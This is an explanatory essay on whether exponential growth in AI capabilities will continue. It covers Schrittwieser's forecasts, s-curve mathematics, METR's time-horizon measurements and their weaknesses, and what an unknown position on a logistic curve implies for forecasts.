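# Extrapolating exponential growth in language model capabilities: the s-curve argument and the sudden passing of human level

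## The argument and the curves it relies on

A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text and then train it further to follow instructions. More recently, they have also used language models as agents, which run programs and carry out tasks of many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, with an agreed way of scoring the answers, given to successive models. For several years, some benchmark-based measures have grown by a roughly constant factor in each equal period. This is exponential growth, and people disagree sharply about what it implies for the next few years.

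People who extrapolate exponential growth in AI capabilities argue that growth which has been steady for years will most likely continue at about the same rate in the near term, even though it must eventually flatten out. They also argue that such growth looks negligible while AI is far below human ability, then carries AI past human ability in a short time. The usual reply is that every exponential eventually becomes an s-curve, which starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off.

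### Schrittwieser's essay and the Hacker News discussion

Julian Schrittwieser set out the argument in an essay dated 27 September 2025. He works at Anthropic and previously worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, programs that outplayed the best humans at Go and other games. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he was responding to claims that AI progress had stalled and that the industry was a bubble. He wrote that these claims reminded him of early 2020, when politicians and journalists kept discounting the Covid pandemic long after anyone who extended the curve of cases could see roughly when it would arrive and how large it would be.

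He also thought that people draw the wrong lesson from AI's mistakes. When a model makes errors in writing a program or designing a website, they conclude that AI will never do such work to a human standard, even though a few years earlier a machine attempting these jobs was science fiction. Today's errors are good evidence of how capable a model is now, but rather poor evidence of how fast models are improving.

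He turned to measurements for the rate. One set, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Another compared models with professionals in a range of industries, and he found GPT-5 already "astonishingly close to human performance" in that comparison. He extended the trends because he saw no reason to expect such consistent ones to stop suddenly.

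The next day a user called lairv posted the essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One of the first people to reply copied out Schrittwieser's predictions:

- by the middle of 2026, models will work on their own for full eight-hour days;
- before the end of 2026, at least one model will match human experts across many industries;
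- by the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

The trend held for the first of these, at least in software work, if one accepts the figure of 12-hour tasks that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives for its model Claude Opus 4.6. The other two require more than extending the trend line, since "matching experts" depends on which experts and which tasks.

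The same reader was unconvinced, writing that self-driving cars, glasses that replace phones and life in the metaverse had all been one or two years away for a long time, and that here was another breakthrough with the same timeline. That is a fair worry about forecasts in general, but it gives no reason to think these particular measurements are misleading. Others in the discussion pointed out that Schrittwieser's employer, Anthropic, sells the technology. That is a reason to give his choice of evidence somewhat less weight, but METR, not Anthropic, made the task-length measurements.

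The Covid comparison drew the objection that Covid cases did not keep growing exponentially either. One commenter replied that nobody was saying growth would go on forever, which is physically impossible, and restated the argument in two points. The first was that after a long and predictable history of growth, more of the same is the most likely outcome in the short term. From a random point on an s-curve, the curve usually continues its recent trend for a short distance. The second was that people find exponential progress hard to see. Capabilities may seem to barely improve while they are far below human level, and then go from just below it to far above it very quickly.

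The pandemic is a better example than the s-curve retort suggests, because by the time it flattened it had reached nearly every country. The comparison's real weakness is that nobody has a rough upper limit for AI, whereas epidemiologists know from the start that a virus cannot infect more people than there are.

### Exponential growth, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period, whereas linear growth adds the same amount each time. Although "exponential" means "very fast" in everyday speech, exponential growth in the mathematical sense can be slow, as with savings that earn 1% a year.

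The most convenient way to state the pace is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If the quantity starts at y0 and its doubling time is T, then after a time t it stands at

y = y0 × 2^(t/T)

Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, gives two shortcuts for working with exponential growth. Something that grows by x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks, and the same rule works for months or years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000. A measure that doubles every seven months grows by about 10% a month and becomes about a thousand times larger in a little under six years. If it doubles every four months, that takes three years and four months.

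The table below compares the two kinds of growth, using two series from a special report on mathematics in Inference, an online review. Both start at 1. One adds 10 at each step and the other doubles. The last two columns show the logarithm of the doubling series and an s-curve that starts out like that series.

| Step | Adds 10 each step | Doubles each step | Logarithm (base 10) of the doubling series | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,025 |
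|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 41 | 16 | 1.20 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 61 | 64 | 1.81 | 60.3 |
| 8 | 81 | 256 | 2.41 | 205 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 | 3.01 | 512.5 |
| 12 | 121 | 4,096 | 3.61 | 820 |
| 14 | 141 | 16,384 | 4.21 | 965 |

The doubling series is smaller than the other for the first five steps. It is slightly larger at the sixth and ten times as large by the tenth.

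The logarithm column shows why charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic scale. On this scale, equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so the gap between 1 and 10 is as tall as the gap between 10 and 100. The logarithm of the doubling series rises by about 0.6 every two steps throughout the table, so the series appears as a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. A forecaster extrapolates by extending the line.

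The scale also makes a slowdown easier to spot. If the line bends towards the horizontal, the quantity may still be rising, even by larger amounts than before, but it is no longer growing by the same factor in each period. People arguing about AI often confuse continued progress with continued exponential progress. Evidence that progress will not stop next year does not establish the much stronger claim that it will continue at the same exponential rate.

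### The s-curve

Most growth that looks exponential uses up something it depends on. Crozier, in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, gives the example of smartphone ownership in the United States. Early sales grew exponentially as publicity and supply spread, but the number of possible buyers was limited, and growth fell towards zero as they ran out. Deaths in China from the 2003 SARS outbreak followed a similar path. Almost nobody is immune to a new virus at first, but over time immunity or isolation leaves fewer people it can infect.

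The standard formula for a curve of this shape is the logistic function:

y = L / (1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here t is time and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A forecaster has to supply or estimate the other three values.

L is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens out. As t grows, the term containing e shrinks towards zero, and y approaches L without reaching it.

k sets the pace. Far below the ceiling the curve is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of 0.693/k, so a larger k squeezes the whole climb into a shorter period.

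t0 is the date of the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper. Changing it slides the curve to the left or right and leaves its shape alone. When t equals t0 the formula gives exactly L/2, which is why the inflection point of a logistic curve lies at half the ceiling.

The s-curve in the table has L = 1,025, k = 0.693 and t0 = 10. It is barely distinguishable from the doubling series at step 4 and 6% below it at step 6. At step 10 it is at half its ceiling and half the value of the doubling series.

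One can also describe the curve by how fast it grows at each moment:

growth per unit of time = k × y × (1 - y/L)

Without the bracket, this would be exponential growth. The bracket slows growth to 99% of the exponential rate at 1% of the ceiling, 50% at half the ceiling, and 10% at nine-tenths of the ceiling. A logistic curve therefore stops being exponential well before its inflection point. In the table, the s-curve multiplies by 4.0 over the first two steps, by 3.4 between steps 6 and 8, and by 2.5 between steps 8 and 10, even though it is still getting steeper throughout. So showing that AI has not yet reached the midpoint of its s-curve does not show that its growth is still exponential.

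A real process need not brake the way a logistic curve does. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* (a sigmoid is another name for an s-curve) works through several alternatives to the logistic brake, including one that stays off at first and comes on suddenly later. A quantity with that kind of brake would follow the exponential until it was near the ceiling, so its inflection point would lie well above half the ceiling. Forecasters usually choose the logistic curve because it is simple, but using it also assumes that growth will slow down as a mirror image of how it sped up.

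### "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids"

The blogger Scott Alexander discusses the slogan in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He describes a familiar exchange in which one person shows a chart of AI capabilities climbing towards a line marked "High", and another redraws the curve so that it levels off below the line. Alexander finds the slogan annoying but grants that it is true, since any process of growth eventually runs into physical or practical limits. He objects that the slogan doesn't specify when this will happen.

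It also leaves open the height of the ceiling, which matters at least as much for the second claim. If human level is 100 on the table's scale, the doubling series passes it after 6.6 steps. (One number is a simplification. As a reader in lairv's thread objected, "human performance" is not a single point, and it would be more informative to ask what percentage of people a model outperforms.) The s-curve with a ceiling of 1,025 passes 100 after 6.8 steps, so its later flattening makes almost no difference. With a ceiling of 120, the curve takes 9.2 steps to reach 100, then rises a little further and levels off. With a ceiling of 80, it never reaches 100. All three s-curves are sigmoids, so someone who knows only that AI progress is a sigmoid cannot tell which to expect.

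Both claims can hold even if growth eventually stops. The first requires growth to last through whatever period the forecaster has in mind. The second requires a ceiling well above human level, and growth that keeps its pace until AI reaches human level. Either claim can also fail without the other. Growth might continue for years and still leave AI short of human ability, if the initial distance was large. Or growth might stop next month, in which case AI progress would no longer be exponential, though an exponential would still pass a fixed mark quickly.

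A critic on Hacker News thought that restricting the first claim to the short term made it uninteresting, since an investment that pays 500% a year does worse than a savings account if the rate lasts only a week. Someone replied that the METR trend had already held for more than five years, and that models were close enough to human experts in many fields that one or two more years would be enough. Other participants denied that models were so close, saying that they still made routine errors no expert would make. Whether the short term is long enough depends on how many doublings remain. An eightfold improvement on some measure would take three doublings. That is 21 months at the older pace Anthropic reports for task length, one doubling every seven months, and about a year at the recent pace of about four months. A thousandfold improvement would take about ten doublings, too many for the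 short term at either pace.

Another critic called the argument impossible to refute, because it predicts either a little progress or a lot of progress soon. This objection has some force against the two-point version, which includes neither a rate nor a date, but much less against Schrittwieser, who gave dates.

Unlike the slogan "all exponentials end", some objections include a reason to put the ceiling in a particular place. In the same discussion, people argued that developers had already used most of the worthwhile text on the internet, or that language models cannot learn anything lasting after training. Whether or not these claims are right, someone can check them.

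The slogan also covers only one way for a trend to break. In a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2025), Becker, a researcher at METR, defended straight lines on a logarithmic scale as a sensible default for forecasts, because they had persisted while the scale of AI systems changed enormously. He thought they might bend in either direction. The line could flatten if the supply of computing power and other inputs grows more slowly. It could steepen if researchers find another advance as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, or if AI systems start speeding up their own improvement through better software alone.

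## What is measured, and in what sense it grows exponentially

The trend that Schrittwieser and Becker extend comes mainly from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so it describes how hard the task is, and a model with a two-hour horizon need not work for two hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Schrittwieser's prediction that models would work on their own for eight hours therefore differs slightly from a prediction of an eight-hour horizon, though people often treat the two as the same.

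### From timed attempts to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person from one second to 30 hours. Picking out the system script from a list of four file names takes about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty takes about eight hours. A program scores every answer.

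Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work. They set the length of each task at the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages the logarithms, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. They had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

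Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, working as an agent with access to tools, and each run counted as a success or a failure. Longer tasks generally had lower success rates. To summarise a model's record, the researchers fitted a success curve, which gives its probability p of completing a task that takes a human a time t:

p = σ(β(log h - log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))

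They fitted h and β to the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with an h of two hours and a β of 0.86 has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task, a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour task. Its 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is typical of the models in the paper, where the ratio was between four and six.

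The function σ is again the logistic function, with a ceiling of 1. Here it describes how one model's success varies with task length. It has no bearing on whether AI progress over time follows an s-curve.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

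Finally, to find the trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon h against its release date and fitted a straight line. From GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They got the interval by repeating the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the tasks and runs. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

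They trusted the slope of the line more than the horizon of any one model. Tasks of the same human length differ a good deal in how hard they are for AI. If a suite happens to contain easy ones, every model's horizon comes out too long, which moves the whole line up but hardly tilts it. METR also tried a linear and a hyperbolic trend, and the exponential fitted the data much better than either. (It rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no slowdown to fit one to.)

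### The values METR has published

In January, METR (2026) replaced the original suite with a larger one of 228 tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1, and remeasured 14 models. On 3 March it corrected its fitting procedure by removing a penalty that had made the success curves too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. The table lists figures from before and after the correction separately.

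| Model | Released | Original suite | Larger suite, before the correction | Larger suite, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | – |
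| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 14.5 hours | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | – | – | at least 16 hours |

Estimates for individual models vary a lot. The original paper gave o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, which differs from both figures in the table, and GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% when METR changed the task suite.

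The doubling time since 2019 is about 196 days with either suite, although METR did not run the models from before 2023 on the new tasks and reused their values from the original suite. Fits that start later give faster growth. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the larger one. For models released since 2024, it is 109 days on the original suite and 89 days on the larger one. So progress has probably sped up, but the measured speed depends considerably on which tasks are in the suite.

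All these doubling times predate the March correction, which would change them only slightly. Cutting the newest model's horizon by 20% removes about a third of one doubling, and at 89 days per doubling, there were about seven between early 2024 and the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The table's figure for Mythos, given in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is only a lower bound. It is consistent with a trend that either stayed the same after February or sped up.

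On 20 November, METR published a new round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

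### Exponential on which axis?

Whether progress looks exponential depends on what the vertical axis measures. Percentage scores cannot grow exponentially for long. The latest models in Kwa and colleagues' paper completed about half of the tasks, so that score could double only once more, no matter how good later models became.

Epoch AI, a research institute, avoids this limit with its Capabilities Index, which gives each system a single ability score. The scores are estimated together with task difficulty, based on which tasks each system solves. A task counts as hard if only strong models solve it, and a model counts as strong if it solves hard tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compare this approach with METR's in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR ties its measure to how long tasks take people, which is a reference point outside the tests. Epoch's index has no such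 reference point, so it can combine many benchmarks, but its scores are harder to interpret.

Epoch's index rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, which is linear growth. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

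The trend may have steepened again at Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot check much of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

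Linear growth on Epoch's index and exponential growth in METR's time horizon can describe the same progress. In METR's formula, a model's chance of completing a task depends on the difference between log h, where h is the model's time horizon, and log t, where t is the time the task takes a human. Log h therefore acts as an ability score and log t as a difficulty score. Log h has risen by a roughly constant amount each year, so h has grown by a roughly constant factor. Epoch's index would also grow exponentially if Epoch published 2 to the power of a tenth of the score. The same models' gain of 14 points a year would then appear as growth by a factor of 2.6 a year.

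"AI capabilities are growing exponentially" is shorthand for exponential growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the hours they take humans. Hours are a sensible choice because people know what an hour of work is. But equal steps on METR's plot represent equal gains in ability only if each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by about the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a single curve for all models, which could take any smooth shape that never fell.

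The flexible curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a typical 25-minute task is barely harder for AI than a typical 3-minute task. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's plot. The flexible curve also better predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting. Much of this improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation.

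They then plotted their ability scores in place of time horizons. After they stretched and shifted the scores to fit METR's axis, the plot was almost identical to METR's, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their own corrected time horizons matched METR's plot less well. They think this is because an ability score draws on a model's results across all the tasks, so a flat stretch in one part of the range barely affects it. METR's plot may therefore be a better record of ability than of time horizons.

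Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's data, so their argument matters little for extending the trend line, but it does matter for interpreting ratios. The newsletter Understanding AI divided GPT-5's horizon of about three hours by GPT-2's two seconds and suggested that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder". The ratio is correct for working times but not for difficulty, because the scale of difficulty has no natural zero, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

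Nobody knows how difficulty rises with human time for tasks much longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship continues. If difficulty levelled off for very long tasks, a steady rise in ability would make the time horizon grow faster than exponentially. If difficulty rose more steeply, the horizon's growth would slow even though ability kept rising at the same rate. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original paper, sees a good argument that the horizon's growth must eventually speed up, because an AI system as general as a person would have an infinite time horizon.

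Some critics reject every choice of axis, as Gregory Lewis does in his August 2026 essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. Even if he is right, a forecast for a particular measure can still prove true or false, but the inference from that measure to "capability" would be unsupported.

### Weak points in the measurement

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and its lengths for the other 26 are guesses. The best models are now at the upper end of this range, where a handful of tasks and some technical choices have a large effect on the results.

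An analysis that METR published in March 2026 shows how large, using Claude Opus 4.6:

| Treatment of the data | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 hours |
| Adjustment for noise in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
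| Private tasks only, with the noise adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

A better record on short tasks can lower a model's horizon. The logistic curve assigns a very low probability to failure on very easy tasks, so when a model carelessly fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task. The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few publicly available machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a small number of tasks can affect the result.

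The task lengths are noisy because people vary widely in how long they take. METR expects a single timed attempt to fall within a factor of three of a task's true length only 80% of the time. For researchers' estimates, the factor is four. The tasks listed as longest are there partly because someone overestimated their length, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR considers its adjustment for this very uncertain. Most of the alternatives it tried gave results within its published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction.

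The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. An error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

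The doubling time itself would be wrong, however, if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, because the lengths of long tasks would then be too short relative to the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Kwa reports a similar worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham, that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The seven-month trend since 2019 spans such a large range of task lengths that errors of this kind hardly affect it. The three- or four-month doubling times depend much more on the long tasks, so they are less certain.

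A time horizon also depends on whose working time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues gave some real tasks from METR's own software to its maintainers and to outside contractors, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times, so a time horizon is best read as a measure of how long tasks take a capable newcomer. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark whose task times are estimates for an engineer already somewhat familiar with the code. On METR's own tasks, it doubled every 143 days for models from 2024. Part of that gap may arise because the SWE-bench estimates understate how long the easier tasks take.

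Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the approach to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at seeing what was on the screen. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

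METR found similar exponential trends in these other domains. If those trends hold, a shorter horizon mainly means that models reach a given level later. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is between five and seven doublings behind, or three to four years at seven months per doubling. In some domains, though, time horizons make little sense. On questions about videos, METR found that the time a person needed had little to do with whether a model succeeded.

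Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and come with clear instructions. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that AI agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole rather than with an automatic test.

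### What Kwa still defends, and what his critics dispute

Kwa gave his own view in a note for METR in January 2026 because he thought many people were overstating the precision of the measurements and drawing conclusions the evidence did not fully support. METR had by then estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

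He also warned that the horizon does not show which jobs people can hand over to AI. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR cannot measure horizons at such high reliability. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that AI can take over, since a more capable model may need help less often but fail in ways that take longer to sort out.

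He still defends the rate of improvement on software and research tasks, one doubling every six to seven months over the long run. Extending that trend gives a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Recent models are ahead of the trend. METR's corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, which is just under four doublings short of 167. Those doublings would take until spring 2028 at seven months each, or until spring 2027 at four months each.

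Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) disputes that such lines describe real work. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data released by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in that work than the forecasts imply. He also finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than either an extension of METR's chart or *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, would predict.

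The shorter horizons are expected, given the limits METR lists. The slower growth is more serious, because a constant gap only pushes back the forecast dates, while a growing gap means the doubling time is wrong for the work people care about. Four months is too short to establish that the gap is growing, since it covers about one doubling at the recent pace and little more than half of one at the older pace.

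Kwa still gives a good reason to take the possibility seriously. Developers now train their models extensively on tasks that a program can grade. A program can also grade METR's tasks, so they resemble the training more closely than most work does. If developers do more of this training each year, models will improve faster on METR's tasks than on work that only a person can judge. The messiness comparison in the original paper cannot rule this out, because a program graded the messy tasks too and the newest model in the comparison dates from early 2025.

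## What an unknown position on the curve implies

A measured doubling time describes past growth, so a forecaster needs a further reason to expect it to last. The commenter who restated Schrittwieser's argument in two points suggested one by asking which way an s-curve usually goes just to the right of a randomly chosen point. The implied answer is that it carries on as before. On this argument, someone who has no idea where AI is on its s-curve should still bet that the trend will continue.

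Being at a random point on the s-curve is a good reason to expect more growth, but a poor reason to expect the same rate of growth, which an exponential forecast depends on.

### Growth from a random point

Dividing the logistic formula for growth by the current level y gives the relative growth rate, with L the ceiling and k the pace as before:

relative growth rate = k(1 - y/L)

An exponential has a constant proportional growth rate. On a logistic curve, this rate starts just below the growth constant k and keeps falling as the curve rises, but it never reaches zero. The curve is therefore still rising at every point, which can be shown without sampling points at random.

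How fast the curve rises from a random point depends on how long it spends at each level. If s stands for y/L, the share of the ceiling reached so far, the logistic formula rearranges to

s / (1 - s) = e^(k(t - t0))

The left-hand side is the ratio of the quantity's current level to the amount left before it reaches its ceiling. This ratio grows exponentially throughout, even as the quantity's growth slows. Its doubling time is always 0.693/k, the same as the quantity's doubling time when it is far below the ceiling.

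On a logistic curve, the ratio of the level reached to the distance left below the ceiling keeps doubling at the pace of the original exponential growth. This ratio is 1/99 at 1% of the ceiling, 1 at half the ceiling and 99 at 99%. The climb from 1% to half therefore takes log2(99), or about 6.6, original doubling times, and the climb from half to 99% takes just as long. Since the inflection point is at half the ceiling, a random moment in this rise is as likely to fall after it as before it.

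A quantity past the inflection point of a logistic curve is above half its ceiling and can never double again, which is a problem for the argument. Only 26% of the time the curve takes to rise from 1% to 99% of its ceiling comes before it reaches 10%, the stretch in which the growth rate is at least 90% of its original value.

The table shows what happens next from five starting points. Time is measured in original doubling times, so an exponential would grow 2-fold in one period and 8-fold in three. On the logistic curve, growth over the next period is 2/(1 + s). The last column shows what a forecaster would predict by assuming that growth over the most recent period will repeat three times.

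| Share of the ceiling now | Growth over the last doubling time | Growth over the next one | Growth over the next three | Forecast for the next three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99-fold | 1.98-fold | 7.5-fold | 7.9-fold |
| 10% | 1.90-fold | 1.82-fold | 4.7-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 20% | 1.80-fold | 1.67-fold | 3.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 50% | 1.50-fold | 1.33-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 90% | 1.10-fold | 1.05-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |

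The second and third columns support part of the commenter's claim. Wherever the point lies, the growth factor over the next doubling time is at most 11% below the factor over the last one. Extending the most recent growth a short distance is therefore roughly right anywhere on the curve, including near the top, where recent growth is close to zero. But the error compounds over longer distances, and from half the ceiling, extending recent growth for three doubling times predicts almost twice the curve's actual value.

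Schrittwieser's forecasts extend the seven-month doubling time that METR fitted to years of data. From September 2025 to the end of 2027, that is almost four doublings. Growth can keep its long-run pace for that long only if AI is low on its curve, and assuming that AI is at a random point on the curve gives no reason to think it is.

The missing premise is that the growth rate has not yet fallen, which is strong evidence about position on a logistic curve. If the relative growth rate is still at least 90% of its original value, the quantity has reached at most 10% of its ceiling, and the inflection point is at least 3.2 doubling times away. METR's time horizon appears to meet this condition comfortably, since it has grown faster for models released since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019. A single logistic curve could not produce this speedup, because its relative growth rate only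 falls. The "sustained history of growth" that the commenter mentioned supports the forecast, and the random point adds almost nothing to it.

If growth slows suddenly near the ceiling, the absence of a slowdown so far is no evidence that one is far away.

### How far away the inflection point is

Anyone willing to guess the ceiling can calculate the distance. The curve reaches its inflection point when the ratio of what it has reached to what remains is 1, and the ratio doubles once per original doubling time, so

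doublings until the inflection point = log2((L - y)/y)

If the ceiling is 1,000 times today's level, the inflection point is ten doublings away. If the ceiling is 100 times today's level, the inflection point is 6.6 doublings away, and if it is 10,000 times, 13.3. A tenfold error in the ceiling therefore moves the inflection point by only about 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at seven months per doubling, or 13 months at four.

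A forecaster can therefore rule out a bend next year without knowing the ceiling precisely, provided there is some reason to put the ceiling hundreds of times above today's level. But even with a ceiling a million times above today's level, the inflection point is only 20 doublings away, which would take less than seven years at the recent pace.

The longest time horizon METR has measured is at least 16 hours. If the ceiling were 160 hours, about one working month, growth would already be 10% below its original rate, and the inflection point would be 3.2 doubling times away. Over the next three doubling times, the horizon would grow 4.7-fold, compared with eightfold under exponential growth. If the ceiling were 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work, the horizon would stay within about 6% of the exponential for the next six doubling times, which is two years at the recent pace.

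### Objections from the original discussion

One critic of the random-point argument replied that the flat stretches before and after the rise make up by far the largest part of an s-curve, and that people leave them off their charts because they are boring. If that is right, a random point will usually show little or no growth.

An s-curve levels off after its rise. The stretch before the rise looks flat only on a linear scale, where all the values are tiny compared with the ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, it is the steepest part of the curve. A quantity at a millionth of its ceiling is already doubling as fast as it ever will, and it can keep doubling for a long time before the rise is visible on a linear chart.

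The objection does show that the even odds of being before or after the inflection point depend on an arbitrary choice, which is to count only the rise from 1% to 99% of the ceiling. If the count starts at 0.1% and still ends at 99%, 60% of the moments fall before the inflection point. A logistic curve has no first or last moment, so the whole curve can't be sampled evenly, and the odds for a random point are undefined until someone chooses where to start and stop.

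Someone else thought the question was meaningless without the curve's parameters, like seeing a coin land heads once and asking what the next flip will most likely be. An s-curve goes up whatever its parameters are, so the direction is known, but the objection is fair about the rate. If the ceiling is unknown, growth over the next three doubling times could be anything from almost none to almost eightfold.

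However, the coin comparison leaves out the record of past doublings. METR's series runs from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is more than 14 doublings. Most people who saw a coin land heads 14 times in a row would suspect that it was biased toward heads.

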